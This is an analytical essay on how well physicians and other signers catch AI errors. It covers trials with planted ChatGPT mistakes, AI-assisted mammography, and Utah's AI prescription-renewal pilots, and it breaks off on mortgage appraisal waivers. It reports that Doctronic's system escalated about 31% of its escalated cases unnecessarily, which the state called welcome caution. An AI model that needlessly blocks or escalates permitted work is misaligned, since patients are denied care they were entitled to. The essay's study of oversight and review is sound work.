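A language model gives advice in fluent sentences, often with reasons, which might make its errors more persuasive. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 participants were registered physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

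Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the score averages all six cases and the flawed set's three sound recommendations did no harm, the drop on the flawed cases was about twice as large. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician. Training evidently didn't stop flawed advice from lowering these physicians' scores, but without an untrained group the trial can't show whether the course helped.

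The task in a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) was closer to signing a document. Twenty primary care physicians received 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it. Between 13 and 15 of them failed to deal adequately with the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, epocrates reports. All but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. The study doesn't show that AI drafts are worse than replies doctors write themselves, which can also contain mistakes.

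People also defer to other people. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Traditional sign-off may therefore have had much the same weakness before AI, such as when an engineer checked a trusted colleague's drawings.

There seems to be no comparable published experiment in which practising lawyers, auditors or engineers had to catch planted AI errors, and the medical results may not fully apply to them. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when people can check its output with little effort, such as by looking at the part of an image it has marked. Checking a diagnosis, by contrast, takes much the same reasoning as making one. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the legal cases reasonably well. A lawyer who trusts the software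 can still discover that a case is invented by searching a database, but may be as suggestible as a radiologist when judging whether a real case supports the argument.

### When the human is the weaker half

Human review can also make good AI output worse. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 American physicians on complex written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the physicians gained so little. They may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impressions.

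The largest trial in this field, MASAI, tested replacing some of the human checking in breast screening with AI. It randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University.

With AI, the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%. A fall of that size implies that nearly nine in ten mammograms went to a single radiologist. The remaining concern was that fewer readers might miss more of the dangerous cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results on cancers found between screenings, which were 1.55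 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

In the trial, the second radiologist added little for most women once AI was in use. This result doesn't extend to the first radiologist, because the trial had no group screened by AI alone. The AI and the radiologists together still missed about one cancer in five. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

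Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), an announcement that accompanied a paper in *Science* that October, reports a much wider gap between doctors and AI. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that play a panel of doctors, questioning the patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. An earlier paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describes the test. A doctor or an AI starts with a short summary of a difficult case from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A separate model holds the rest of the record and reveals a finding only when asked for it, so the doctor or AI has to decide what to look for.

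MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the difficult cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians, even with reference materials. On more common emergency cases, the AI scored 80%, about 1.7 times the physicians' figure. Specialists would normally handle the difficult cases, but none took part, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). The simulation also couldn't show whether patients would do better, and Microsoft plans a hospital study, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

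The study compared doctors with MAI-DxO. It didn't test a doctor reviewing MAI-DxO's output, so the results don't show that a reviewer would only get in the way. In 100 difficult cases, the AI would get 17 wrong and the doctor would get 36 right, but how many of those 17 the doctor would get right can't be determined from the averages. It could be none, in which case the doctor would have no correct diagnoses to add, or it could be all 17. If the mistakes were unrelated, it would be about six. A reviewer might also notice that a diagnosis doesn't fit a test result without knowing the right diagnosis.

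Review can do harm too, by replacing correct answers with wrong ones. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose the reviewer corrects six of the AI's 17 errors. If they also change three of the 83 correct answers to wrong ones, 14 errors remain and the review was worthwhile. If they change ten, there are 21 errors and the patients would have been better off without the review.

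The reviewer's job gets harder as the AI improves. At an error rate of 1%, 1,000 cases contain ten errors and 990 correct answers. A reviewer who corrects five of the errors does more harm than good if they also change more than five correct answers to wrong ones. Few people are reliable enough at a difficult task to stay under that limit. This is a decent argument for letting reviewers stop a document and ask for a second look, but not overrule the AI on their own.

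### Ways to make reviewers better

One remedy is to have the signer reach a conclusion before seeing the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 70 American physicians. Some diagnosed each case before seeing GPT-4's analysis, while others saw the analysis first. In both groups the AI then compared the two opinions and criticised each. Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they judged first and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The 3-point difference between the two orders had a confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of judging first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI's analysis first.

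Physicians scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the task that would most affect a patient, when the AI gave its analysis first. Among physicians who judged first, seeing the AI's analysis raised the score on these decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

One reason may be that the AI tended to repeat the doctors' diagnoses. The physicians who judged first gave the AI their conclusions, and it was supposed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 29 of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, all three matched in only 3% of cases. An office that wants two independent opinions should therefore keep the signer's draft from the software and the software's draft from the signer.

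Other studies conflict on whether people are more accurate when they judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) summarises one in which physicians who judged first were more accurate, and another in which veterinary radiologists who judged first were less accurate because they rarely changed their minds afterwards. Judging first makes people less likely to adopt the AI's mistakes, but it can also make them less likely to correct their own.

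The form of the AI's explanation may matter more. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's answer as a plain diagnosis, as a ranked list of five possibilities, or with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors.

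The model's step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. The plain diagnosis and the list of possible diagnoses had no statistically clear effect. When both the model's top diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists with the list matched the model's answer 80% of the time, against about 30% in the other two groups. This is surprising because doctors use such lists to keep an open mind.

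Part of the benefit may have come from better advice rather than better checking. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis and 65% when it ranked five possible diagnoses. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage in an analysis that adjusted for these differences in accuracy, but not when the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong.

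The software could also show how certain its answer is. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 30 American pharmacists checked whether photographed pills matched a prescription. Each did 100 checks unaided and 100 with AI. Half saw only the AI's result (match or no match), and half also saw a chart of its estimated probabilities.

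Unaided, the pharmacists caught 81.2% of the wrong pills. When the AI mistakenly approved wrong pills, they caught 76.7% with the plain version and 83.3% with the chart. The AI made this mistake only twice for each pharmacist, and each group had 15 pharmacists, so the plain-version group caught 23 of 30 and the chart group caught 25 of 30. A difference of two catches could easily be chance.

The experiment is more informative about whether a somewhat biased reviewer is still better off with AI. Pharmacists caught 91.8% of wrong pills when the plain version correctly flagged them, and 76.7% when it missed them. If the AI spots a share *a* of all wrong pills, pharmacists using it will catch 91.8*a* + 76.7(1 − *a*) percent. This beats their unaided 81.2% as long as the AI spots more than about 30% of the wrong pills. The AI in the experiment spotted far more than that, so it helped overall despite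 the bias. But it also led to more false alarms. When the AI wrongly flagged the right pills, pharmacists accepted them only 81.2% of the time, compared with 94.6% unaided.

Perhaps the most relevant experiment for professional licensing tested whether responsibility itself makes people check better. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave 96 licensed physicians ten cases from a question bank for China's medical licensing exam. The physicians diagnosed each case, then saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and could change their own if the two disagreed. Physicians told they bore full responsibility got 59.6% right, compared with 59.2% for a control group. The confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 8.9 percentage points to a gain of 9.8, so a modest benefit is possible.

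A third group, told that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers, scored 49.6%, which was lower than the control group, but the difference was not statistically conclusive. A fourth group, reminded of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, scored 71.7%, 12.5 points more than the control group. Both groups changed their answers more often than the control group, but only the fourth did better, so deferring to the AI can't alone explain the gain.

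Rules that make the signer responsible for an AI's mistakes mostly resemble the full-responsibility condition, so they may do little to make the signer's checks more accurate. Reminders each time the signer and the AI disagree seem more promising, but they can't help when both make the same mistake, and they may become less effective with repetition. Kim and colleagues found that pharmacists lost more trust in an AI that wrongly challenged their correct decisions than in one that showed the same kind of wrong advice from the start.

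Seeding errors is the least tested remedy. A manager would add known mistakes to the signer's ordinary work, count how many the signer caught, and remove the rest before the documents went out. Researchers use seeded errors to measure automation bias, but no published trial appears to have tested whether regular seeding makes licensed professionals more careful.

Even without that benefit, seeding would measure a signer's catch rate, which few signers or regulators now know. If an engineer caught 40 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%. The planted errors would have to resemble the real ones, which is difficult when nobody knows what the software gets wrong.

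### With a licence at stake

No participant in these experiments could lose a licence or be sued over an answer. Real stakes might make people more careful, but they could also make signers more likely to agree with the AI if following it seems easier to defend than overruling it. Liu and Wu's result doesn't settle this, because an on-screen statement is not much like the threat of a disciplinary hearing.

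Laboratory tasks also contain far more errors than real work does. The pharmacists' AI was normally 98.5% accurate, but the researchers chose images that reduced its accuracy to 79% to observe enough mistakes. Participants met an error in about one of every five checks, compared with one in 65 in practice. In Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, half of the mammograms showed cancer, while radiologists in MASAI's standard group detected it in about one in 200. People who see frequent mistakes have a reason to stay suspicious. Someone who has approved 60 correct documents in a row, with hundreds more waiting, may well do worse than the laboratory figures suggest.

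Most of the experiments lasted about an hour, which is too short to show how a reviewer's skill changes over time. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced Polish doctors who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before their clinics introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, the rate in procedures without AI was 22.4%. Differences in patients or season might explain the change. But if the loss of skill is real, a signer who is qualified to check the software today may be less qualified after a year of using it.

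The limited evidence from real workplaces gives less reason to worry that professionals copy AI output wholesale. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial in working clinics, a statistical classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from notes by those who had not. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used AI-drafted replies to patients only 19.4% of the time. Neither result shows how many of the AI's errors the professionals caught in the text they used.

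To find out whether signers catch the AI's errors, an independent expert would have to check a random sample of signed documents without seeing the AI's answers. The sample would need to include documents on which the signer and the AI agreed. Agreement rates alone, such as those from Utah's trials of AI prescribing, don't show whether a doctor who agreed with the AI had checked its answer or simply accepted it.

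## AI prescribing in Utah, 2025 and 2026

Utah has judged its trials of AI prescribing mainly by how often doctors agree with the software. The trials began with prescription renewals. On January 6, 2026, the state announced that Doctronic, a company whose AI answers health questions online, could use its software to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. This was the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). A doctor approves every renewal in the first phase, but under the agreement doctors would later review only a small sample.

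### The Doctronic agreement

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can sign regulatory mitigation agreements, which suspend enforcement of named rules for one company during a limited test. The agency that normally enforces the rules must also sign. For Doctronic, that was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses and disciplines Utah's doctors. All three parties had signed by October 24, 2025, according to the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The 12-month term began that day, more than ten weeks before the public announcement.

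The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed practitioner has already prescribed the drug. It can't start a treatment or change a dose. The list of eligible drugs has about 190 entries, including contraceptives and common medicines for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It excludes controlled substances and injectable drugs. Doctronic charges $4 for each renewal, according to Medical Economics (2026).

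A renewal goes as follows:

1. An outside company verifies the patient's identity, and the patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software matches the name on the label to the patient. It then looks for a more recent prescription through Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records between doctors and pharmacies. If the dose or schedule has changed, a doctor takes over.
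3. The software asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and lab tests.
4. The software applies clinical guidelines, then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and refer it to a Doctronic doctor if something looks wrong.

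The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software sends the renewal directly to the pharmacy and a physician reviews it afterwards. After that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected that in such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

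Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Doctronic's two founders helped write the study. Diagnosing a new complaint is also a different task from deciding whether to continue an old prescription. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) called the evidence from before the launch limited. The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often physicians agree with the AI, among other things, but it sets no minimum rate for moving to the next phase.

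### The named prescriber

Schedule A of the agreement lets Doctronic use AI to authorize renewals without the division treating this as unlicensed practice. It also relaxes some telehealth rules. The division accepts the software's questions in place of the clinical history that a human provider would have to take and document, and it doesn't require the software to keep a medical record that the patient can obtain. However, Doctronic must log each decision the AI makes.

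Another clause protects the doctor whose name goes on the prescription. The division will not discipline a provider who works for Doctronic and relies on the AI, so long as the provider takes part "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient or with another health care provider. The waiver covers unprofessional conduct as well as unlawful conduct. (The clause places the chapter on physicians in Title 59, which is Utah's tax code, but its link leads to the right chapter in Title 58.)

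Suppose a doctor is the named prescriber on 5,000 renewals in a month and has looked at none of them. Schedule A comes close to making this lack of involvement a condition for protection, although it was the offence in the case of the Virgin Islands engineer who lent out his seal. A doctor who phones a patient to ask about a side effect loses the clause's protection and is subject to the ordinary rules. There is some logic to this, because a doctor who has spoken to the patient has had a chance to notice a problem, but it also gives a cautious doctor a reason not to call. The clause probably doesn't cover the physicians who review renewals in phase one, since they do more than supply a name.

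Utah has promised not to enforce the licensing standards for the responsible clinicians against a named prescriber who meets the conditions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes these standards to patients as "untouched", which is true only in the sense that they still exist.

Two of the four functions of a signature remain more or less intact. The signature still identifies someone, because every prescription carries a physician's name, licence and national provider number. It also still controls access to the drug, because the pharmacist can't fill an order without a prescription. After phase one, however, the software issues that prescription by itself.

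The biggest change is in what the doctor vouches for. A doctor's name on an ordinary prescription implies that the doctor considered the patient. According to the FAQ, a physician approves each refill "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". A physician who approves through the protocol vouches for a procedure and may know nothing about the patient.

The named prescriber no longer faces discipline for relying on the AI, but under the agreement patients can still sue anyone they could have sued before. According to the FAQ, companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a health law professor there, said that courts had not worked out who is liable for AI errors, mostly because nobody had yet asked them to.

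According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Renewals cost $4 each, so a patient would have to buy more than 50 in six months to raise the cap above $200. In May 2026 the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals made under the pilot. In its FAQ, the office tells patients that companies in the program may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

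### The first five months

In May, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review them agreed with 91% of its recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. Physicians thought this was right in 69% of those cases and overly cautious in 31%.

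The table applies all of these percentages to the same 100 requests. It is based on only the first physician's opinion and on the assumption that a physician who called an escalation overly cautious would have renewed the prescription.

| Per 100 requests | Physician would renew | Physician wants more information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| AI escalated the case | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
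| Total | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

The AI's decision matched the physician's on about 85 of every 100 requests. Renewing every request would have matched on about 74, so most of the agreement comes from easy cases. The requests on which physicians wanted more information matter more for safety. There were about 26 of these per 100, and the AI had escalated 19 of them, or about three-quarters. That share rises to about 90% if requests that a second physician approved are no longer counted as needing more information.

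That second opinion could only raise the approval rate, because a case went to another physician only when the first had doubts about renewing. A second physician might also have had doubts about some of the renewals the first approved, but none reviewed them. The 97% is therefore the share that at least one physician accepted. Two physicians would both have accepted at most 91%.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The published percentages can't confirm this, because second physicians saw only the disputed cases. They disagreed with the first physician in most of those cases, which suggests that many were close calls. The state rated the risk in the disputed cases as generally mild.

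Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals. As licensed doctors, they had their own reputations to protect, but their employer needed good results to reach the cheaper phases. They judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fainting spell, the reviewer would probably not learn of it and would agree with the recommendation. Mello had criticised the original plan for lacking an independent evaluation, and the state has since started one.

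The published results are percentages, and the number of cases does not seem to be public, though Fierce Healthcare described the sample as small. The uncertainty in the percentages depends on that number. If there were 250 requests, the AI recommended about 180 renewals, and the 95% confidence interval for the first physician's agreement runs from about 86% to 94%. With 50 requests, the interval would run from 78% to 97%.

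*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, said the results looked very reasonable, and the state described the AI's overcaution as welcome in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more of the cases it had escalated unnecessarily. That would save patients an appointment, but a less cautious system might also approve some of the cases it had been right to escalate. The figures from the first five months would also no longer describe the version in use.

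### What 250 cases can rule out

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

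Suppose phase one ends after 250 renewals with no serious harm. If the true chance of serious harm is *p* per renewal, the chance of seeing none in 250 is

(1 − *p*)²⁵⁰

This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, a clean record in 250 cases is consistent with a true rate as high as 1.2%. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides three by the number of cases, gives nearly the same answer. At a rate of 1.2%, 100,000 renewals would seriously harm about 1,200 patients.

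The true rate is probably much lower, because most of the drugs are low risk and the patients already take them. But the trial can't quickly establish that. If the 1,000 renewals in phase two also caused no serious harm, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the state would need about 30,000 renewals without serious harm.

The calculation also assumes that somebody would notice the harm and connect it to the renewal. A patient who takes a 90-day supply of the wrong drug may become ill after the results have been collected. Because a doctor approves every renewal in phase one, a clean record there reflects the AI and the doctor together, and is little evidence of how the AI performs alone, which phase three depends on.

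### The medical board asks for a suspension

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the program immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that each refill requires a new clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or check for side effects and new drug interactions. Patients who keep refilling without that assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

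State officials refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill in phase one, and that medical professionals had examined the plan before the launch and secured many changes. The officials also reminded the board that its role was advisory and complained that 11 of its 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting.

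The reply about phase one was accurate but addressed only part of the objection. The state is using phase one to decide whether it can later drop that review. A suspension in April would have removed little immediate risk, but the board's argument, if correct, is a strong reason against phases two and three.

National groups took the board's side. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) sent the board a letter urging it to press for strong safeguards. Doctors have an interest in keeping this work, although it isn't clear how many want it at $4 a renewal. The board and the office have since set up a joint working group.

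The office answered more fully in its May memorandum, which compares the AI with how renewals happen in practice. A doctor covering for a colleague often works through a queue of refill requests with little attention to recent tests. Utah already lets a pharmacist dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed without the prescriber's authorization. If the alternative is a busy doctor's quick approval, a program that asks about side effects every time may be an improvement.

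The memorandum also concedes the main weakness of that comparison. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. The AI has only a text conversation and a record of past prescriptions, even though this is the type of care where old test results and earlier visits matter most. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record or offer a free telehealth appointment. It recommended only that the company encourage patients to do one or the other and record why a patient declined. One reason was that about 22% of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider, and a strict rule might shut them out.

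One reason given in the memorandum for the lighter rule was that the drug list excluded medicines that need routine lab monitoring. The rest of the memorandum doesn't fit well with this. It describes kidney tests as relevant for metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes requiring recent lab results for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and for three drugs that prevent blood clots. For the anti-clotting drugs, the AI would also have to ask about signs of bleeding before each refill, and the patient would have to see a doctor after about 90 days.

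The state later removed flecainide and butalbital from the list. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones. Butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills, can be habit-forming.

### Still in phase one

Doctors were still approving each renewal seven months into the partnership, by Fierce Healthcare's count. The state had also lengthened phase one. Originally, the pilot could advance after 250 cases in total. Under the revised terms in the office's FAQ, each group of drugs advances separately, once Doctronic fills 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves it.

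This change is sensible because 250 renewals of allergy tablets would provide very little evidence about renewals of blood thinners. It also makes the test much larger. The drug list has at least nine classes of medicine, and if those are the groups, Doctronic needs at least 2,250 prescriptions to take all of them out of phase one. The upper limit from the rule of three would still be 1.2% for each group.

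There seems to be no public report of any group reaching phase two. It is also unclear whether the agreement continued past October 2026, when its 12-month term ended. The original text allows one extension of up to 12 months, which Doctronic had to request at least 30 days before the term ended, but the FAQ allows up to two extensions. Under the FAQ, the office decides whether to continue the Doctronic pilot, and renewal is not automatic. The FAQ doesn't announce a continuation.

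### Legion and Nolla

Utah's agreement with Legion Health covers renewals of psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants, but not controlled substances or antipsychotics. The software must pass the patient to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, pregnancy or signs of mania, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The state again waives some disciplinary rules, but patients keep all their legal remedies.

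Nolla Health's pilot lets AI write a first prescription, whereas a renewal continues a drug that a human practitioner once decided the patient needed. The AI assesses an adult's acne from photographs of the face and structured questions, then chooses from a set of approved treatments. It may prescribe only topical medicines, such as creams. The program excludes people who have severe acne or are pregnant or breastfeeding.

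Accounts differ on how many physicians check Nolla's first prescriptions and how often later ones are reviewed. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that "a licensed physician" reviews each prescription for the first 100 patients, while the office's FAQ requires approval from two independent physicians. According to the article, physicians then review prescriptions daily for the next 500 patients and check a sample weekly after that, but the FAQ lists these reviews as weekly and then monthly. The FAQ may be describing a standard template, in which case Nolla's signed agreement would take precedence.

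A second reviewer adds less if both reviewers can fail for the same reason, such as having seen the AI's recommendation first. The same is true of two identity checks on a remote notarization.

| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals of about 190 drugs | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | First prescriptions and refills for acne |
| Doctor reviews before sending | First 250 patients, later 250 prescriptions per drug group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
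| Doctor reviews after sending | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 500 patients |
| Later review | 5% to 10% each month | A random sample each month | A sample, weekly or monthly |
| Required agreement with physicians | No figure in the original agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

Legion's first threshold allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests, so physicians must agree with the system at least 98.4% of the time. Doctronic's results would have failed it, at 91% by the first physician's opinion and 97% when a second could overrule the first. Nolla's threshold is 95%, so a system like Doctronic's would pass only if the second physician's opinion counted. A numerical threshold therefore means little unless the agreement also defines how to count a disagreement and who reviews the requests.

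Nolla's pilot began in September 2026 and runs until October 5, 2027. The state has also approved August AI to renew prescriptions and Expect Fitness to design pelvic floor exercise programs, though neither had started by early October. About 40 more proposals were waiting when the state gave its presentation to the medical board.

### Federal law

Utah can suspend only its own rules, and the 1951 federal amendment still requires a prescription from a licensed practitioner for most of these drugs. The state relies on the physician's name on each AI renewal to address this requirement. According to the FAQ, a licensed practitioner still issues the order.

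It is less certain whether a doctor can prescribe for a patient by approving a protocol in advance. Doctors do something similar with standing orders, which let a nurse vaccinate people the doctor has never met. But a licensed nurse applies a standing order to each patient in person, whereas a program would apply the protocol in Doctronic's later phases.

Leaving out controlled substances is mainly a safety measure, but it also avoids a conflict with federal rules, which require the prescriber to personally sign electronic prescriptions for these drugs. Utah cannot waive those rules.

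The FDA also regulates medical devices, which can include software meant to diagnose or treat disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, if they can review the basis for a recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Doctronic's system arguably comes close to meeting those conditions in phase one, when a physician reviews everything. Once it sends renewals to pharmacies on its own, there is no professional to review its recommendations. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, which could be a problem for Nolla.

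Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether its software is a device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the launch. The FDA has so far signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal program, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That lets the pilots continue but doesn't settle what the law requires, and the agency could still decide to intervene.

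H.R. 238, a bill that Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced in January 2025, would let AI itself count as a practitioner under the 1951 rule if the state authorizes it to prescribe and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized it. Schedule A might satisfy the state condition for as long as it lasts, but only the FDA can meet the other. The bill would remove the federal reason for putting a doctor's name on the prescription. It would also require the company to get an FDA review, which Utah's pilots began without. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before early January 2027.

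### License a company or authorize a function?

Utah's agreements are temporary, and the state has begun to consider what should replace them. Its slides list several options. In one, AI would work under a doctor's oversight, much as many nurse practitioners did under written agreements. Another is modeled on a doctor's career, with an FDA evaluation in place of medical school, a "digital residency" that the state monitors, and discipline by the licensing division afterwards. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes an article in which the physician Eric Bressman also called for a licensing framework, arguing that medicine standardized its training to protect patients from unproven practitioners.

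Two outside proposals differ on what the state should approve. A model act from the Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank, would license a company as a provider. The AMA's October 2026 governance framework would instead authorize a defined function, such as renewing a particular group of drugs for stable patients.

The difference would matter most when a company wanted to prescribe more kinds of drugs. A doctor's licence is broad enough that a skin specialist may legally prescribe heart drugs, restrained mainly by professional judgment and the risk of a lawsuit. If a company's licence worked the same way, a firm that had proved itself on blood pressure tablets could add blood thinners without further approval. Under a function-based system, it would need new evidence and a new authorization. Mello has warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a modest first approval soon leads to much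 wider use. The AMA's approach would be slower, since a regulator would have to consider every extension separately, including ones that are obviously safe. The AMA's members also compete with the software, so they have less to lose from delay than patients who can't get an appointment.

Software updates are a problem for both designs. A licensing exam is useful because the doctor who passes it is the same person the following year, but a company can replace its model overnight and keep the same name and function. Either design would need to specify which changes require a new test. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to follow the procedures in its proposal, but the proposal includes regular updates and continuous improvement.

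A licence would also make a company harder to remove. Utah can end any of the current agreements at any time and for any reason, and the companies have no property right in taking part. A professional licence normally comes with a right to a hearing before the state can revoke it. In the Hyatt Regency case, that process took more than six years. A company with a similar licence might be able to keep prescribing to thousands of patients while it contested the revocation, unless the law let the regulator suspend it first.

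## Whether liability and licensing will keep a human signer

AI prescriptions in Utah's trials still carry a doctor's name. Some American mortgages and eye examinations no longer require even the name of the professional who used to sign off on them, and both changes began years before the trials.

### Mortgages without an appraiser

Before making a mortgage loan, a lender normally hires an appraiser to inspect the house, compare it with recent sales nearby and certify that the valuation is an unbiased opinion. Inflated appraisals contributed to the failure of hundreds of savings banks in the 1980s, and in 1989 Congress required federally regulated lenders to use state-licensed appraisers for many loans.

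Regulators exempt loans that qualify for sale to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy a large share of American home loans, from their appraisal requirement. The companies' own rules required an appraisal for these loans, but in 2016 and 2017 the companies began waiving it widely, first for refinancing and then for purchases.

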